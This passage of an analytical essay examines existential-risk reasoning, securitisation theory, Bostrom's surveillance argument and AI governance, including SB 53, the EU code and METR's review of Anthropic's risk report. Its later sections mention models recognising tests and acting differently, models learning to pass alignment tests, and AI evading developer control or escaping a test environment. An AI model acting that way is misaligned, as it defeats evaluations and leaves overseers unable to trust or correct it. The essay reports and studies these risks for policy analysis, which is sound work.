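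Stern and Wiener want a White House office to review major counter-terrorism plans before the government acts. Had the office existed in 2002, it would have received the same bad intelligence as everyone else. Even if it had accepted a 90% chance that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, it would still have had to estimate the chance that Saddam would use them, or give them to terrorists, in an attack that killed 500,000 people. If that chance was 1%, the expected toll was 0.9 × 0.01 × 500,000 = 4,500 deaths, far below the 35,000 that Davis and colleagues expected from the war. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Stern and Wiener quote, likewise thought the danger too remote to justify the war even if the inflated estimates had been accurate. At 10%, though, the expected toll was 45,000, and the war would have passed the review. Nobody had good evidence for choosing between 1% and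 10%, but a reviewer would have had to ask for an estimate, while most of the public argument was about whether the weapons existed.

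## Existential risk as a claim about security

Critics fear that if extinction outweighs every other harm, officials can use the threat of it to excuse secrecy, mass surveillance and war. American officials defended the invasion of Iraq as protection for one country and its allies, and an official who claims to be protecting the whole human species could ask for much more. In the 1990s, before Bostrom wrote about existential risk, scholars of international security began studying how such excuses win acceptance.

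### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Securitisation theory comes from the Copenhagen School, whose leading members are Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. In this theory, a speaker with authority, such as a president, tells an audience that the survival of something they value is under threat. The theory calls this the "referent object", traditionally the state. If the audience agrees, the speaker gains permission for measures that ordinary politics would rule out. According to *Climate Change and Global Security* (2022), scholars associate securitisation with stronger executive power, suspended rights, secrecy, state violence and a weaker rule of law.

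Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that an issue becomes securitised when the claim of danger persuades people, whether or not the danger is real. Securitisation theory also uses "existential" more loosely than Bostrom does, because the threat may be to the survival of a single state.

Wæver meant the theory partly as a warning. Many of his colleagues wanted governments to treat poverty, gender inequality and the environment as security issues. He thought they had not considered how the us-and-them thinking of national security would affect those issues.

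In 2012 the security scholar Olaf Corry separated threats from risks. A threat would cause harm directly, like a hostile army on the border. A risk concerns the conditions that make harm possible, like lax controls at laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Corry's "risk" has nothing to do with whether anyone knows the probabilities, so it differs from Knight's. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use a version of the distinction that adds ordinary politics:

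| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something's survival | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that officials can manage |
| What the speaker asks for | Defence against the danger | Better governance and more resilience | A balance with other goods |
| What the description justifies | Secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions and safety margins | Compromise |

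Cost-benefit analysis belongs in the last column because it weighs safety against other things people want. Existential-risk calculus has the same form, but a stake as large as Bostrom's 10⁵² lives could in practice justify the same measures that a threat would.

### Securing humanity

Some scholars want to securitise extinction deliberately. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) argued that national security is a poor framework for human-made dangers that could destroy civilisation or the species, and that it might make them worse. States that arm against one another, for example, add to the weapons that endanger everyone. He also saw serious limits in "human security", which focuses on individuals, and proposed making humankind the referent object instead. In a related article, *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, he called humanity's capacity to destroy itself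 a material revolution that overturns established ideas about security.

Security scholars use "macrosecuritisation" to mean an attempt to rally people against a danger above the level of the state. Sears concluded that such attempts have failed mainly because great powers put their own security first. Buzan and Wæver had suggested a reason: states hold people's loyalty better than humanity does, because a state has outsiders to define itself against. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) similarly attributes the failure to states' attachment to their own identities, but suggests that changing those identities could make common security possible.

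Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that the logic of security can be transferred so easily from states to the human species. Wæver modelled that logic on the national security politics that developed in the United States from about 1940. People who apply it to the whole planet may also carry over its focus on enemies and emergency measures.

Critics of existential-risk reasoning argue that the word "humanity" makes everyone look equally exposed to danger and equally responsible for it. This criticism fits some catastrophes better than others. Extinction would kill everyone, but a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world would fall unevenly on rich and poor. Responsibility is uneven even for extinction, since only nine states have nuclear weapons. A total of expected deaths leaves out who creates a danger and who pays to prevent it, so the objection is a reason for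 analysts to work out both and report them alongside the total.

Hobson and Corry's worry about risk is harder to answer. They fear that if governments treat every condition that makes harm possible as a security matter, emergency measures could spread through everyday life and stay there. Unlike a threat such as a hostile army, which can withdraw, these conditions never disappear, and almost any line of research might contribute to them.

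Someone also has to decide what humanity is and how to protect it. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would make these decisions and serve powerful states while claiming to speak for all. They don't estimate how likely this is. The rivalry that Sears blamed for past failures makes such a united elite unlikely soon. A single government could much more easily invoke human survival for its own purposes.

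### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Hobson and Corry's most dramatic example is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls do both good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One black ball would be a way for anyone to make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the punishment, 8,000 people in a world of eight billion would want to.

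Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would make great personal sacrifices to cause destruction. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

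He argues that general protection would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. To illustrate the policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software scans for suspicious behaviour, and an officer who sees something alarming can send police or a drone. He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output.

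Bostrom attaches several conditions to the argument:

- He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.
- It supplies only a pro tanto reason for surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.
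- In practice, it might be prudent to start with partial measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials.
- Building such a system creates a risk of totalitarianism even if nobody means to misuse it. Requiring several independent bodies to approve its use might reduce that risk.

Cremer and Kemp overstate Bostrom's position when they call the panopticon his "preferred solution", because he declines to judge whether it would be desirable overall. Another critic, in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, grants that Bostrom argues only pro tanto, meaning that other considerations could outweigh his argument. But in his paper's opening summary of policy implications, Bostrom writes that general protection would need worldwide real-time surveillance, without mentioning the danger of totalitarianism. He also writes that, as far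 as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower able to impose safety measures on everyone else would theoretically be enough. A government looking for an excuse could quote either passage and leave out the conditions.

Bostrom predicts that if nuclear weapons that were easy to make had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Cheney's rule, applied to suspects with a 1% chance of being plotters, would produce about the same ratio. Bostrom is describing how frightened people might behave, not recommending the policy.

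His second condition allows an analyst to weigh surveillance against its dangers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a black ball will devastate civilisation this century, and surveillance would cut that to 5% but raise the chance of a permanent global tyranny by one percentage point. Surveillance then does more good than harm only if the tyranny would be less than five times as bad as the devastation. If the devastation would leave survivors who could rebuild, someone who values the far future as highly as Bostrom does in his 2013 paper should think the tyranny much worse than that. Existential-risk reasoning can therefore count against surveillance. Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by preventing a worse one from being built in a panic. Nobody has good evidence on whether surveillance would raise or lower that risk.

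### The danger of the response

Cremer and Kemp support their idea of response risk with examples of what they call the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to reassert their authority. Forty-five days after the September 11 attacks, the United States adopted the Patriot Act, which allowed the indefinite detention of migrants without criminal prosecution. Fear of sudden nuclear war had earlier led the country to give the president sole power to order a nuclear attack and to make the military highly secretive.

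A study of natural disasters found that more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. This suggests that the provisions may have contributed to the deaths, but governments may also use more of them where hospitals and relief services are already failing.

Cremer and Kemp add that the people who run surveillance systems often create the worst dangers themselves, through weapons programmes and large technology companies, so watching private citizens would do little to reduce those dangers. Bostrom partly agrees, since he thinks stronger control at home could make conflicts between states worse.

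Cremer and Kemp think banning or delaying dangerous technologies deserves more attention. They point to a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. Bans are most promising for technologies that need large facilities, which inspectors can find. If people could build a weapon from household materials, enforcing a ban would itself require intrusive policing.

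None of these cases is an argument against estimating probabilities. Opponents can challenge a government's claim that a danger has a 0.1% probability and that its measures would halve that figure. They have less to examine if the government says only that survival is at stake. Cremer and Kemp reply that numbers can make guesses look more scientific than they are. That is a fair complaint about how officials might present an estimate, but officials could also frighten people without giving one.

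### Nuclear weapons and too little alarm

Rendall thinks the larger mistake over nuclear weapons was a failure to treat them as a threat to humanity. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines how such a dangerous technology came into use and became so hard to remove. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, or even a world government. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which reviews the years from 1944 to 1951, also finds that such radical schemes can attract broad support. But President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea.

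Rendall argues that by the time people widely recognised the danger, too many social arrangements had formed around the weapons for anyone to remove them easily. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before people know how harmful it will be.

Incentives then kept the weapons in place. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, although they would make any such war far more destructive. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because the nearest generations get most of the benefit, while later ones bear much of the expected harm. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year, a leader who serves four years faces a risk of about 2%, which may seem tolerable in exchange for avoiding other wars. If each later leader makes the same choice, the risk over a century reaches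 39%.

Surveys suggest that many Americans and Russians think nuclear war has a sizable chance of killing them, yet most don't list it among their country's biggest problems. This is a problem for Cremer and Kemp, who expect voters to reject catastrophic risks they know could affect them. People may recognize the danger but think they can do nothing about it, or that it is far in the future.

The two accounts of the nuclear age are compatible. Cremer and Kemp's examples of secrecy and presidential power come from a state protecting itself against an enemy, while Rendall regrets that governments never agreed to protect humanity from the weapons. The American record therefore can't show whether an effort on behalf of humanity would have been equally undemocratic. Rendall's argument is also incomplete, because nobody knows whether international control would have lasted, or what a world authority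 strong enough to enforce it would have done with its power.

Rendall expects the same pattern with climate engineering. If governments cooled the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, they might feel free to keep burning fossil fuels. A war or pandemic could interrupt the spraying, and temperatures could soar. He thinks AI might follow the pattern too, if controlling it turns out to be a continuing task that people can fail at in any year.

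### How American texts describe AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who work at an organisation concerned with global catastrophic risks, looked for these ways of speaking in 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, technical experts and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" and "adversary", and counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together.

President Biden's 2023 executive order mostly used the language of risk. "Regulation" made up 20.3% of its codes and "militarization" 1.6%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the figures were 3.3% and 10.7%, and the report mentioned China 696 times. This contrast is not very surprising, because a body set up to study national security could hardly avoid military language.

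The word pairings are more informative. Across all the texts, "regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times. "Risk" was about three times as common as "threat" overall, which explains only part of that gap. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. This fits Corry's view that talk of risk goes with ordinary rules and talk of threats with defence, though counting words can't show that the language caused the policies.

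The coding also depends on the researchers' judgment. For example, they classify a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, as treating AI as a threat to humanity. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It uses the word "risk" rather than "threat" and does not call for emergency powers.

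The study gives a more mixed picture of national security than Sears did. A government that makes AI companies protect their models from Chinese spies may also keep those models from terrorists. The United States ended its biological weapons programme for its own reasons, which made the world safer. But in a race for powerful AI, concern for national security could make governments less cautious, or even lead one to attack a rival's data centres.

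Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour the language of risk as a step towards handling AI through ordinary politics, but Hobson and Corry fear that this language could make emergency measures permanent. The content of a rule matters more here than its label. A requirement to report how a company trained and tested a large model resembles what governments already ask of drug and aircraft makers. Government control of every AI system above a certain capability would be a much bigger step, and the study suggests it would probably require securitisation first.

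### The charge of distraction

Another political complaint is that talk of extinction helps AI companies by drawing attention away from the harm their products do now, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and a 2023 editorial in Nature both made versions of it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument as follows:

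1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to focus on systems that don't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of present AI.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

They find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives have also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the dangers of their products. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

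Swoboda and colleagues also question whether attention to one problem must reduce attention to another. They cite a 2023 analysis that found that online searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on it still received funding. They accept that some choices conflict. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent extinction.

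This is a good answer to the claim that present harms have dropped out of politics, but interest in AI ethics might still have grown faster if nobody had talked about extinction. The evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024, and one author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Finding no evidence that extinction talk attracted investment is also weaker than finding evidence that it didn't.

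Even proof that attention had shifted to extinction risk from AI would not show that the shift was a mistake. Some shift is reasonable if AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction, but almost any shift is a waste if the chance is one in a billion. People who call the subject a distraction are therefore relying on an estimate of the risk, whether or not they state it. A company's interest in the debate is a reason to check its claims, but it is not evidence of how large the danger is.

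### What evidence can settle

Many of the political claims can be tested. Researchers could count how often emergency powers outlast the emergency. They could randomly assign people to read a warning about either extinction or a smaller disaster, then ask which surveillance measures each group would accept. Before-and-after comparisons of laws and research budgets could show whether concern about future AI displaces work on present harms, if researchers could separate its effect from that of other changes during the same period.

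Cremer and Kemp make both a testable claim and a claim about values when they ask who defines an existential catastrophe. They say that the field's dominant approach combines totalism, longtermism and transhumanism, the belief that technology should transform human beings. They think this combination is rare. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of views that includes totalism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. This evidence is indirect, and a direct survey of researchers and the public could measure how much their views differ.

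Such a survey could not show whose values are right, as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge. It also could not settle whether a lasting halt to technological progress would be a catastrophe, or how much freedom is worth giving up for safety. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, goes further and questions whether survival should be the goal of nuclear politics. She points out that under nuclear deterrence, survival depends on the threat of total annihilation.

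Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the likelihood of extinction separately from how bad it would be, and to put policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens. Future generations, who in Rendall's account bear much of the burden of nuclear deterrence, could not attend. An assembly could still say how much surveillance its members would accept in return for a one-point cut in the risk of catastrophe, but it would need someone else to estimate whether a particular surveillance system would achieve that cut.

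## Decisions about advanced AI when the probability is disputed

Governments are already writing rules for advanced AI, though their advisers' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten or more. Some warnings have recently become much more urgent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody will overthrow the government. The article calls this view an outlier even among people who fear AI, most of whom expect such dangers in a few years.

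### Whether AI is a low-probability case

The philosopher Huw Price thinks many people who dismiss the danger have overlooked a basic rule of safety. As Price (2023) puts it in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, a NASA contractor, had warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected, and the managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in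 disaster, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

Price admits the AI case is less clear-cut. The Thiokol engineers had designed the part they were worried about, and NASA had people whose job was to assess their advice. The engineers could also examine seals from earlier flights, some of them damaged. AI researchers can study models that misbehave, but it is much harder to judge the risk of extinction from a misbehaving model than to judge the risk to the next launch from a damaged seal.

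Price also considers the objection that his rule invites Pascal's mugging. He answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This answer isn't quite enough, because a mugger can also claim to be completely honest. The relevant probability is the one a listener should accept, which Price concedes depends on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm.

But his answer can hold even for someone who strongly doubts the experts. Suppose an official sees only a 1% chance that the median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament was right to put the risk at 3%, and otherwise counts the risk as zero. The official's estimate is then 0.03%, or three in 10,000, three times Buffon's threshold for ignoring a probability. So the danger as a whole is not a case of Pascal's mugging, although a single rule might change it only slightly.

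Price's suggested safety standard is less convincing. Airlines have about 100,000 flights a day and, he assumes, about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. But he doesn't say what would count as a flight for AI. It could be a new model, a year of development or the whole technology, and the standard would be far stricter for the whole technology than for each of a thousand models. Even a single one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people means 800 expected deaths, well above the 120 that Kent thought no government would accept from a collider.

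Price concludes that people who want to set the danger aside should bear the heavier burden of proof. He compares this with emergency rooms, where doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and with criminal courts, where the prosecution bears the burden because convicting an innocent person does such serious harm. The court comparison also suggests an argument against restricting AI, since a restriction harms people who may have done nothing dangerous.

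### The argument from legitimacy

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using extinction forecasts in policy rests partly on a view of what governments may do:

1. A liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. Nobody can justify a particular probability of extinction from AI to a reasonable sceptic.
3. So a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of such a probability.

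*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* urges governments to reject restrictions on AI development and to adopt policies that are "helpful even if the risk is negligible". It puts the burden of proof on whoever calls for restrictions. Its example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Most of the losses would fall on the companies and researchers who benefit from these models, and a government would have to explain why they should make that sacrifice for a speculative future danger.

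This need not contradict Price, because the two burdens can apply to different decisions. Weak evidence is enough to justify studying a danger, which costs little, but halting an industry is expensive and coercive, so it needs much stronger evidence. Price's slogan is about when to take a danger seriously and offers little guidance on what people may then do to others.

The first premise is harder to apply than it looks. If a government lets companies build powerful AI, it exposes everyone to whatever risk there is, including people who reasonably reject the belief that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that permitting something differs from forbidding it, but that distinction is itself controversial when a mistake could kill the people who objected. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that anyone who used low estimates to defend restrictive policies would deserve the same scrutiny,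 but low estimates are mostly used to defend permissive policies, which their rule doesn't cover.

A commenter on the essay accepted that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, and asked whether they shouldn't also help if the risk is high. The invented numbers below are the benefits of two policies compared with doing nothing.

| | Risk is negligible | Risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and security rules | 1 | 20 |
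| A halt to development | −100 | 500 |

Narayanan and Kapoor's rule excludes the halt because the halt does harm in the first column. The rule would exclude it whether the chance of the second column was 1% or 90%, although the halt has the higher expected value once that chance passes about 17%. Maximin also ignores the probabilities. The reader's extra condition doesn't fix this. Reporting rules pass because they help in both columns, but if the risk is high they provide only 20 of the 500 units of benefit the government could have had. To judge whether that loss is tolerable, the government still has to estimate how likely the second column is, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

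The same reader noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor are still confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know whether a restriction would raise or lower it. They might have good evidence about how particular restrictions work in practice, but in the essay they leave that argument for later.

### Delay and rivals

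Starting with mild policies and strengthening them later makes sense if there is time to learn. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) is less certain that there is. It borrows the phrase "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report for the problem that AI changes faster than researchers can gather evidence about its effects. Governments that act early may lock in weak or misdirected rules, and those that wait may expose their societies to harm that is hard to reverse.

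A two-year study is an attractive precaution when the government can keep a technology off the market until the results arrive. Waiting is less safe with AI, because companies keep building it while governments study it. If AI is now improving twice as fast as before, it would advance as much during a two-year study as it used to in four years.

Competition between developers also complicates restrictions. Suppose two companies are racing, and the risk of catastrophe is 2% if the careful one finishes first and 4% if the careless one does. If the careful company is ahead and stops alone, the careless one overtakes it and the risk doubles. If both stop for long enough to make their systems twice as safe, and the careful company still finishes first, the risk falls to 1%. A pause can therefore do harm or good depending on who joins it, and an overall estimate of the probability of catastrophe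 is not enough to tell which. This is a serious argument for international agreement, but any developer can also use it to justify continuing, because each can believe it is the careful one.

Anthropic's conduct illustrates the problem. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the critic Nathan Calvin's complaints about the company, including that it abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't provide enough assurance about risk, and that it said "you can't do safety from second place". Competition hasn't ruled out all restraint, however. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved.

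### What the rules ask for

None of the main American and European measures requires a company to state the probability that its AI will end humanity.

| Measure | Test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Whether a model poses a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | In effect since January 2026 |
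| EU code of practice | How probable and how severe each systemic risk is, in words or figures | Voluntary way to meet legal duties that began in August 2025 |
| White House accord | Whether a company has an outside auditor and adequate internal controls | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Whether the government can show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | A draft that Anthropic says it will revise |

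The 50 deaths in SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" are far below what philosophers and economists usually mean by the term. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The low threshold helps forecasters because harm on this scale has precedents. By a White House estimate, the NotPetya malware did about $10 billion of damage in 2017.

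The law specifies the number of victims and the dollar amount of damage, but not how probable a risk must be to count as "material". It can work without that definition because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, and no official has to decide that a model is too dangerous to release. These rules are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, since incident reports are useful even to someone who thinks extinction is impossible.

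The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, could spread at scale, and could significantly affect the European market, health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code of practice singles out four such risks: chemical, biological and similar weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each and to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. But they may give the estimate as a percentage, a range, or a label such as "moderate". Friedman's research on intelligence forecasts suggests that a vague label would convey less information than a figure.

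The White House accord, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, relies on inspection. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor can check whether a company has secured its models without judging how likely those models are to kill everyone. How much the audits reveal will depend on standards that do not exist yet.

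Anthropic's bill would require the most evidence before the government could act. Politico published the confidential draft in October, after Anthropic circulated it in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would override some state laws, and that Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough". Calvin objects that the bill sets an enormously high bar for blocking a model.

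How high the bar is depends on what a court would have to find probable. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a million deaths next month. If the government had to show that the deaths were more likely than not, it would lose, even though the expected toll is 100,000. If it had to show only a substantial risk, it could win. The word "imminent" adds another obstacle, because a 10% chance spread over the next decade might fail on timing alone, even if the disaster could practically be prevented only now. This standard is nearly the reverse of Price's low bar. It makes some sense as protection against officials who claim a catastrophe is coming so they can seize control of an industry, but it would be poor at catching dangers that build slowly.

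### Thresholds for what a model can do

Both SB 53 and the EU code rely heavily on the companies' own frameworks, which mostly use capability thresholds. A threshold requires the company to have certain protections in place once a model can do a certain thing, such as give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Testers can observe what a model does, which is easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Someone still has to decide which abilities are dangerous and how much protection is enough, and those decisions involve at least a rough view of the risk.

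Thresholds can also be hard to measure. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research as the point at which its models let the company make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Anthropic said in August 2026 that its models had not reached that point.

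METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic assessing how fast the company was improving its AI. Its best guess was that by October the pace was about twice that of a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The range includes values above and below the threshold. Whether the best guess meets the threshold is also unclear, because counting only AI's contribution reduces the doubling to roughly 1.8 times.

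In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

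A company can also move its thresholds. Anthropic changed its thresholds for research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its previous risk report and the one in August. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi regards the current policy as a plan that the company can alter at any time, so outsiders have to rely on trust. A threshold that moves as a model approaches it provides little protection. Revision isn't necessarily a bad sign, since early thresholds were partly guesswork, but someone outside the company needs to be able to tell whether a change corrects a poor guess or just accommodates a new model.

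### METR's review of a "low" rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, as low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the part on misalignment as the most formal in the report. That part argues from a series of claims, most of them expressed in words rather than figures. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims, about earlier models, deliberate attempts to train bad behaviour, the training process and the company's tests, each rate such misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

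The combined strength of these four kinds of evidence depends on whether they are independent. Suppose a reader starts at 50% and takes "unlikely" to mean 20% and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 35%. If the four are independent, together they lower the probability to about 1.8%. If they all rely on the same assumption, such as that a model behaves the same way when it suspects a test, they could lower it only to near 20%. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

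METR reviewed this argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but removed nothing.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

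A reader can consistently agree with a conclusion and reject the argument for it. Friedman and Zeckhauser's distinction between a probability and the confidence behind it applies here. Suppose a company's methods would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A reader who began at even odds should then raise the probability that the risk is low only to about 58%, so the rating would be weak evidence even though it could easily be true.

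METR's reason for agreeing matters even more than the rating. If models are safe chiefly because they are not yet capable enough, that safety will disappear as the company improves them, which is its business. A government that recorded only "low" would miss this. METR had already criticized a different part of Anthropic's February report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

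Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks outside auditors can't yet do what many people hope. They can verify that a company followed its procedure, but not that the procedure works, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training has taught the model to pass them. METR also depends on the companies it evaluates for access, as Mother Jones points out.

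Some people who don't fear extinction are also interested in this sort of evidence. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two self-described sceptics see little sign that AI systems act of their own volition. They still want companies and governments to account for the harm these systems could do, and they recommend examining the pathways to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind any figure. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% and someone who thinks it is 20% could learn from the same study of how an AI system broke out of its test environment.

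### Scenario writers and underwriters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to produce probabilities for disasters that nobody has yet imagined. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that God alone knows. Past experience covers only the first group, and analysts tend to assume that nothing worse can occur. The proposal is to move events steadily from the third group to the second:

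1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. The agency combines their estimates with what is known about real disasters, publishes the result and writes another story.

Carpenter and colleagues base their AI scenario on an exercise that American insurers already do. Under the 2002 law on terrorism insurance, the Treasury has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. The scenario specifies even the street corner and the wind. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version in which a terrorist uses a model to make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway.

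In their model, an analyst who doesn't speculate underestimates the total loss. Suppose a disaster happens once in 500 years and costs $50 billion, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. An analyst with a 30% chance of thinking of it unaided will, on average, leave $70 million of that yearly loss out of the estimate.

Having different people write a catastrophe scenario and estimate its probability is supposed to prevent both panic and complacency. Someone who has just written a vivid story about the end of the world may find it too believable. If the story involves $10 trillion of damage, a frightened author who gives it a 1% chance each year gets an expected annual loss of $100 billion, while a sceptical underwriter who gives it a 1 in 100,000 chance gets $100 million. Carpenter and colleagues add that a terrible scenario should not by itself lead to the most restrictive rules.

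However, the precedent supports only half of the proposal. The Treasury mainly asks insurers how much the Atlanta bomb would cost, not how likely it is. Insurers can estimate the cost well because they know what they have insured. They usually estimate probabilities from records, and there are no records of AI catastrophes. A detailed scenario makes the probability even harder to estimate. A bomb at one street corner at 11 o'clock on a certain Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so the underwriters have to decide how broad a class of attacks the scenario represents, and that choice could change their estimate a thousandfold.

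Separation doesn't guarantee a sensible answer either. Before September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism without charging extra. Carpenter and colleagues' model shows that speculation improves on ignorance, but largely by assuming that the underwriters' errors about costs average zero. The scenarios could also help terrorists, or an AI system trying to do something its overseers had not thought of, so the authors would keep some of them secret.

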